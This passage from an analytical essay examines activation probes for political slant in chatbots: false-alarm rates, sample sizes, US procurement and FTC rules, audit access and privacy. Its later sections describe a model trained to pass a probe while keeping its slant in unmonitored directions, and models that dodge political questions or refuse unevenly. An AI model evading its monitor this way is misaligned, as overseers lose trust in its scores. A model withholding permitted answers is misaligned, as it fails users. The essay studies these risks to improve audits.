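If almost no answers are slanted, a monitor that scores every answer can produce far more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose the true rate is one in 10,000, which is OpenAI's upper limit, and a probe catches 90% of slanted answers and wrongly flags 1% of the others. That would be excellent by the standards of the published research. In a million answers, the probe would flag 90 of the 100 slanted ones and 9,999 of the other 999,900. A reviewer would read about 112 flagged answers for each slanted one.

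One remedy is to filter the traffic and score only political answers. If they make up 2% of traffic and include all the slanted ones, the probe scores 20,000 answers and raises 199 false alarms, and nearly a third of its flags are correct. The filter has to be accurate, because the probe never scores the slanted answers that the filter discards, and slant can turn up in answers to questions about parenting or history that do not look political.

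The result also depends heavily on how common slant is, and that is exactly what the audits disagree about. The last row of this table assumes that one political answer in ten is slanted:

| Slanted answers per million | Answers the probe scores | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | All 1,000,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 20,000 political ones | 90 | 199 | 31% |
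| 2,000 | 20,000 political ones | 1,800 | 180 | 91% |

If the Post's account is closer to the truth than OpenAI's, even a mediocre probe would produce mostly correct flags. If OpenAI is right, a probe that scored all traffic would need a false-alarm rate below 0.01% for even half of its flags to be correct. No political probe has been tested on anywhere near enough answers to measure such a rate, which would take tens of thousands of answers that people accept as balanced.

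Adding a text judge helps when slanted answers are rare. Suppose a judge reads the 289 flags from the political answers, confirms 90% of the slanted ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the others. That leaves 81 correct flags and about 10 false ones. This calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the probe's. If both react to formal style or to a politician's name, the judge will confirm many more false flags.

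### How many answers a comparison needs

Flagging single answers is the hardest use of a noisy score. Comparing averages between groups is easier because random errors cancel, but small differences still need a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

answers in each group. For the Princeton effect, d = 0.1 and n is about 1,570. A difference half as large needs four times as many answers, while one of 0.5 standard deviations needs only 63.

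The formula assumes that every answer is independent. Answers from one account are not independent because they share a user, so an auditor with few users needs more answers in total. Asking the same question with memory on and off reduces the number needed, because whatever the question and the user contribute to both answers' scores cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If the two scores correlate at 0.7, about 470 pairs would be enough. This is how the Princeton team could look for such a small effect with 160 people.

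A probe would need more answers than the judges did. If its scores correlate with the judges' at 0.5 and the rest is random noise, a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in the judges' ratings would appear as 0.05 in the probe's scores, and the number of answers needed per group would rise from 1,570 to about 6,280. The extra answers would add almost no expense for a company that already generates millions a day, whereas ratings are expensive. Averaging over very many noisy scores is therefore probably the best use for a probe of only moderate accuracy.

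More data reduces only random error. If the probe's score also rises because a user is conservative, regardless of the answer's content, then averaging over a million answers will give a very precise estimate that is still wrong.

### What a probe would add to text ratings

Text ratings already do most of what an audit requires. Graders can recognise stated opinions, missing arguments and unjustified refusals in any chatbot answers an auditor can collect. A probe cannot judge whether two essays offer equally strong evidence. A sample of answers is enough to estimate how often slant occurs. Anthropic has released its prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders can repeat its test on new models.

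Random sampling works badly for finding the slanted answers themselves. If one answer in 10,000 is slanted, a text judge would have to read about a million answers to find 100 slanted ones. With the probe and the topic filter described above, it would read 289 and find 90. A company needs many such examples to learn which topics or phrasings produce slanted answers. The probe would have to do this better than a small text classifier, which also takes little compute.

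Complete coverage could also reveal a sudden change on one subject. Grok 4.3 leaned left on many of the Post's questions but gave only right-leaning arguments on trans rights, a position that matches Elon Musk's. The Decoder takes this as a sign that someone at xAI intervened on that topic. An annual test with a few questions per topic would do little to show when such a change happened. With 10,000 scored answers a day on the topic, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations between one day and the next would be seven times the standard error of the difference. An operator could detect the shift the same day, provided that it came from the answers and not from a change in what users asked.

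A probe is most likely to mislead when it compares answers given to different users, although it seems well suited to the task, which needs thousands of answers and involves small differences. When memory is on, notes about the user become part of the text that the model processes. A probe that reacts to the politics of that text could show answers to Republicans moving right even if ChatGPT gave everyone the same words. The notes could not mislead the Princeton judges in this way, because they saw only the answers.

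Scoring each finished answer again without the notes would avoid the problem. But a probe on a small open model might score the answers just as well, and an outside auditor could run that probe on answers that users donate.

When auditors compare versions of a chatbot, a change in the average score could come from the chatbot or from refitting the probe. Fitting one probe to a fixed open model and using it to score every version's answers would keep the measure constant.

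Researchers could use a model with public weights to test whether a probe reacts to notes about the user. They would give the model invented notes about Democratic and Republican users, ask it the same questions with and without the notes, and have people who saw only the answers rate them. They would compare those ratings with two sets of probe scores, one taken while the model wrote and one taken when it reread the answers without the notes. If the gap between the two groups of users were much larger in the first set of scores than in the ratings, the probe would be responding to the notes.

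## Government rules, access to models and who would run the monitor

Companies, journalists and researchers ran the audits described so far voluntarily. Since 2025 the US government has set rules on political slant for the language models it buys, and later drafted rules for chatbots sold to the public. The purchasing rules affect what evidence a vendor has to provide and what it can keep secret, though they don't mention probes or activations.

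### Rules for models the government buys

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), in July 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires the model to be a nonpartisan tool. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in its outputs unless the user prompts for those judgments or can readily find them.

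All the order's examples of bias are left-leaning. One is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. The order also lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it associates with distorted output.

A vendor can meet part of the neutrality requirement through disclosure, for example by showing the agency its system prompt or test results. If the vendor breaks the contract terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

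In memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the Office of Management and Budget explains how agencies should apply the order. Every language model vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, user guidance, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. An agency that wants more assurance can also request the vendor's bias evaluations and the methods used. The memo gives the example of testing pairs of prompts on political topics, which is how Anthropic tests Claude for even-handedness.

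Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memo advises them to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May 8 letter to its contracting officers, shows how one agency applies these rules. Its model contract clause requires vendors to test for political bias, using prompt pairs where feasible, and to provide summary results on request. Vendors must also recheck compliance every year, give notice of changes likely to affect neutrality, and let the department log and audit interactions. If a vendor fails to correct a violation, the department can withhold payment or suspend parts of the system. The letter does not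 yet cover the department's management and operating contracts.

The department's definition of neutrality is broader than the order's. Unless a user asks for a particular perspective, a model's answers must not "systematically favor or disfavor" any party or set of political views. A developer could break the clause unintentionally if its model leaned one way on ordinary questions, which makes measurements of slant much more relevant. The word "systematically" suggests averaging over many answers, and a noisy probe is better suited to that than to judging single answers.

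### The FTC's draft for chatbots sold to the public

In the 2025 order, Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate how AI models work in the private marketplace. The Federal Trade Commission's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) proposed applying consumer protection law to political slant. The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices.

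The law firm Covington explains the FTC's reasoning in Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). Companies market their chatbots as accurate and useful, so customers reasonably expect the answers to aim for accuracy and objectivity. A company may deceive them if it deliberately steers answers toward undisclosed ideological aims. "Steering" here means any deliberate shaping of outputs, including through training or instructions, not only adding a direction to the activations. Errors caused by the technology's limits generally don't raise the same concern. A company can reduce its legal risk with a prominent disclosure, but not with one in the fine print.

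The proposal also targets state laws. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) singled out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which it said appears to coerce companies into altering their models' output. The agency argued that federal law overrides such state laws where the two conflict.

The commission approved the draft 2–0 and took comments until July 31, 2026. The Federal Register still listed it as proposed at the end of August, and there is no sign of a final version since. *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, notes that a policy statement is the FTC's least binding tool. All but one of the draft's examples are hypothetical. The one real case is unrelated to politics and concerns a company's claim that its AI could replace customer service staff.

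### Objections and the case in favour

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) want the FTC to withdraw the draft. They argue that a language model has no unaltered, neutral state to which a developer could return it, because making it useful always involves choices about which answers to prefer. They consider those choices speech protected by the First Amendment. They say nobody would call it consumer protection if an agency told newspapers to change their editorial practices or print a disclaimer whenever it thought they had put ideology ahead of accuracy. The three groups also doubt the FTC's account of what customers expect. The FTC cites no survey, and its footnotes show companies advertising different things, with xAI promising "unfiltered answers" from Grok and Anthropic promising that Claude is safe and accurate.

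In a separate summary, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) warns that a vague standard would let officials pressure companies into suppressing answers they dislike. It quotes the FTC's concession that the "exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw".

Free-market groups have similar objections. Purnell and Thierer (2026), in *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"*, share the FTC's concern about a patchwork of state laws, but argue that enforcing the policy would require officials to compare each company's stated ideology with its source code and its model's outputs. They say the government would then decide whether a company had described its politics correctly, and future administrations would use that power against their opponents. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objects that officials cannot easily separate fact from opinion. The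 Cato Institute agrees with the FTC that some state laws threaten free speech, but urges the agency to use its authority with restraint.

The case for applying Section 5 is strongest when a company advertises an impartial assistant but secretly instructs it to favour one party. Customers can't see the instruction, and experiments have found that models instructed in this way change people's views. Sayyed (2026), in comments on the website of the think tank TechFreedom, supports the principle that AI products are not exempt from Section 5, and points to earlier cases in which the FTC acted against misleading claims about them. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) wants Section 5 to cover undisclosed foreign influence as well, and wants labels on answers that rely on sources controlled by adversarial states.

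This argument is convincing when a company has made a specific claim that someone can prove false. It is much weaker when the FTC relies on a general expectation of objectivity, because officials would then have to decide what counts as an objective answer to a disputed question. The proposed remedy, a disclaimer, could protect the company but may not help users much, since noticing the bias did not protect people in the budget experiment with hidden instructions.

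### What a slant score can show

Suppose two companies' models lean left by the same amount on ordinary questions. One model picked up the lean from its training text without anyone choosing it, while executives at the other company ordered the lean. An accurate probe would give both models the same score. Under the FTC's draft, only the second company would have a serious problem, and a prominent disclosure might solve it.

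Evidence of intent has to come from system prompts, training guidelines and internal messages. *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, suggests that companies consider whether they properly document their decisions about steering. Those records would reveal much more about intent than a probe could.

A slant score also cannot establish that an answer is true. This means the two federal principles can conflict. A probe could score an accurate statement about climate change as left-leaning, and rewriting it to lower the score might make it less accurate.

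A validated score could still be useful evidence. A vendor could use it to look for the systematic lean that the Energy Department's clause prohibits. A sudden change in the score on one topic, just after a new system prompt, would give investigators a reason to ask for the prompt. A company could also use the score to support an advertised claim of neutrality. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation similarly suggest using benchmarks to back up claims that companies already make voluntarily.

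Measuring slant could create a legal risk for a company. If its logs showed a consistent slant and it kept advertising neutrality, it could no longer easily claim the slant was accidental. Some companies might therefore prefer not to measure it. The Energy Department's approach reduces this problem by giving vendors time to correct a violation before the department withholds payment.

### Four ways to arrange access

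Outsiders cannot read the activations of closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude. The advice against demanding weights does not rule out a probe, since a developer could keep the weights and share only the probe's scores. But outsiders would then need some reason to believe them.

| Arrangement | What it could verify | Whom the public must trust |
|---|---|---|
| The developer runs the probe and publishes totals | Trends across all answers, if the totals are honest | The developer, for nearly everything |
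| An auditor gets supervised access | The probe's error rates and offset, and how the developer calculated its totals | The auditor, and the developer to supply the model that users actually get |
| Anyone probes a model with public weights | Every step of the test, by repeating it | Whoever runs the product, to use the same weights without hidden changes |
| Outsiders rate text only | The slant of the answers they collect | The raters, and the developer not to treat test questions differently |

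A developer that runs the probe itself can cover every answer without showing users' conversations to outsiders. But the developer's totals can mislead even if every number is correct. If a model leans left by 0.2 on taxes and right by 0.2 on policing, with equal numbers of answers on each, its average is zero. The developer should therefore publish results for each topic, along with the model version, the thresholds and the error rates on each side. The Energy Department's clause has the same weakness, since vendors test their own systems and provide summaries, although the department's right to audit interactions is a partial check.

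An auditor working on the developer's computers could test the probe on answers that the developer had never seen, using ratings from a balanced panel. It could also draw its own sample of unflagged answers to look for slant that the probe missed. Confirming that the model under test is the one the public uses would be harder. The auditor could collect answers through ordinary accounts, feed them to the supplied model and check the probability it assigns to each word. Answers from a noticeably different version would tend to get lower probabilities. For this test, the developer would also have to supply the system prompt and any memory notes, because both affect the probabilities.

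If the auditor worked for the government, this arrangement would come close to the comparison of code, stated aims and outputs that Purnell and Thierer oppose. A private auditor with the right to publish its findings would threaten free speech less, but would need protection from the company that pays it. The constitutional problem is also smaller for models the government buys. Even the three groups that oppose the FTC's draft accept that the 2025 order may be lawful for federal purchases.

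Models with public weights are the easiest to start with. The OMB memo does not require agencies to apply its rules to models they obtain under a free open-source licence, but it tells them to check those models against the two principles before use. An agency could include an experimental probe in that check without anyone's permission. The result would describe the weights rather than the finished product, to which an operator could add a system prompt, web search or hidden steering of the activations. No published political probe has the error rates an agency would need to reject a model on the probe's score alone.

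Outsiders can test any chatbot by rating its answers, and they see the same words as its users. Purnell and Thierer cite The Washington Post's test as a way for people to learn about bias without a government mandate. But outsiders see only a sample of its answers, and a developer could train its model to do well on questions that auditors have published. Auditors can make this harder by changing the questions regularly and collecting answers that users donate, as the Princeton team did through its browser extension.

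The most defensible arrangement would be for the developer to search its traffic with the probe and for outsiders to judge from the text whether answers are slanted. An auditor with supervised access could then check how much the developer's search missed. If the results disagreed, the outsiders' ratings should count for more than the probe, because they are based on what readers see.

### Training a model to pass

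A developer could train a model to produce low probe scores. The model might learn to write more balanced answers, or it might learn to carry the same slant in activations that the probe does not measure. Suppose two internal directions contribute equally to the slant of a model's text, with a value of 0.3 on each, and the probe measures only the first. Training could change the values to 0 and 0.6. The probe score would fall to zero, but the text would be just as slanted.

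A model trained with a penalty on the probe's score could learn to write slanted text without using the probe's direction. This is a realistic concern, because Tam's model still wrote some slanted text after Tam removed that direction.

Choosing between finished models can also make the score less reliable. Suppose a developer has 20 versions that all have a true score of −0.2, meaning they lean left, and the probe's error varies between versions with a standard deviation of 0.05. The version with the score closest to zero would typically score about −0.11. The developer could announce that it had nearly halved the slant when it had only picked the version whose score the probe's error had moved closest to zero.

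The simplest safeguard is to keep the monitor's score out of training and out of decisions about which version to release. An auditor could also keep a second probe, fitted on different answers and at different layers, and report its results only occasionally. A developer with unlimited access to this second probe could learn to pass it too. People should rate a new sample of answers after every major update. If probe scores move toward zero but the ratings don't, the operator should stop using the probe.

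### Setting the zero point

Whoever chooses the texts that count as balanced also decides which models look biased. Here are invented average scores for three models, with three possible zero points:

| Model | Original score | Score with zero at −0.10 | Score with zero at 0.05 | Score with zero at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.10 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.30 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | −0.15 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 |

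With thresholds at −0.2 and 0.2, C looks right-leaning under the first zero point, all three models fall within the thresholds under the second, and A looks left-leaning under the third, even though the models have not changed. A company could even make its own model neutral by definition by setting zero at the average of that model's current answers.

A government could also misuse the choice of reference texts. Officials guided by the 2025 order's list of concepts might choose texts that make an accurate summary of research on discrimination look slanted. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation warn that a future commission could treat a model's answers on climate science or vaccine safety as suppressing accuracy. People disagree about what neutrality means, so no measurement can remove the need to make this choice.

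The operator should publish the reference texts and the zero point before it scores any model, and have people from both parties rate the texts. It could also report results under more than one definition of neutrality, such as equal space and approval by both sides. If it later changes the zero point, it should recalculate the old scores so that the change does not look like an improvement.

A government could require disclosure without officially judging whether a model is slanted. The three groups think the law could perhaps require companies to publish facts such as their system prompts, and they cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some transparency about these prompts. They consider existing benchmarks too unreliable to make mandatory. Slant probes are even less ready, because researchers have not yet validated one on ordinary answers.

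### Records of political conversations

A monitor that covers all traffic processes people's questions about abortion, elections and their own political doubts. Deleting the conversations but keeping the scores would not fully protect these people. If a probe responds to the user's politics as well as to the answer, a list of scores by account becomes a rough list of users' political leanings, which governments, employers or hackers might want. Federal employees have a particular reason to worry, because the Energy Department's clause requires systems that let the government log and audit interactions, though only in line with applicable law and policy.

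An operator can avoid most of this by calculating each score while the model writes, adding it to a total for the topic, and then discarding the score. It should not link scores to accounts or publish totals for small groups. It can also add a little random noise to each total, a method called differential privacy, so that nobody can tell whether a particular answer was included.

For large groups, the noise barely affects the accuracy of the average. If scores run from −1 to 1, changing one answer among 10,000 moves the average by at most 0.0002. Noise of about that size would largely hide any single answer. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average already has a sampling error of about 0.001, five times as large. Protecting a user who contributed many answers would require more noise, or a limit on how many of them the operator counts.

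Reviewers sometimes need to read a flagged answer, and totals are not enough for that. The operator could first try to reproduce the problem with an invented question on the same topic and give reviewers that answer instead. If the operator needs real conversations, it should ask for permission, remove names and other identifying details, and delete the text after the review. These rules would make it hard to study rare cases that depend on a long personal conversation, and an operator may have to accept missing some of them.

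### Blander answers

A model can also get a score near zero by avoiding the subject, for example by calling gun control "a complex issue with many perspectives" and stopping there. A company that is penalized for slant but not for unhelpfulness has a reason to train its model to answer this way. Vague rules strengthen that incentive. The three groups expect developers to over-comply with the FTC's draft, because none could be confident of meeting its standard.

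Avoiding questions can also be partisan. Potter and colleagues, for example, found uneven refusals. A slant probe that scores only completed answers might even rate a model as less slanted because it avoids questions.

An operator should track refusals on each political side and have raters judge whether answers are useful as well as whether they are slanted. It should also record how much of each answer presents arguments. If slant scores improve while that share falls, the model may only be saying less. The monitor should exempt slant that the user requested, because otherwise it would penalise a model for helping a student write one side of a debate. The Energy Department's clause includes such an exemption, applying its neutrality rule only when the user has not explicitly asked for a particular perspective.
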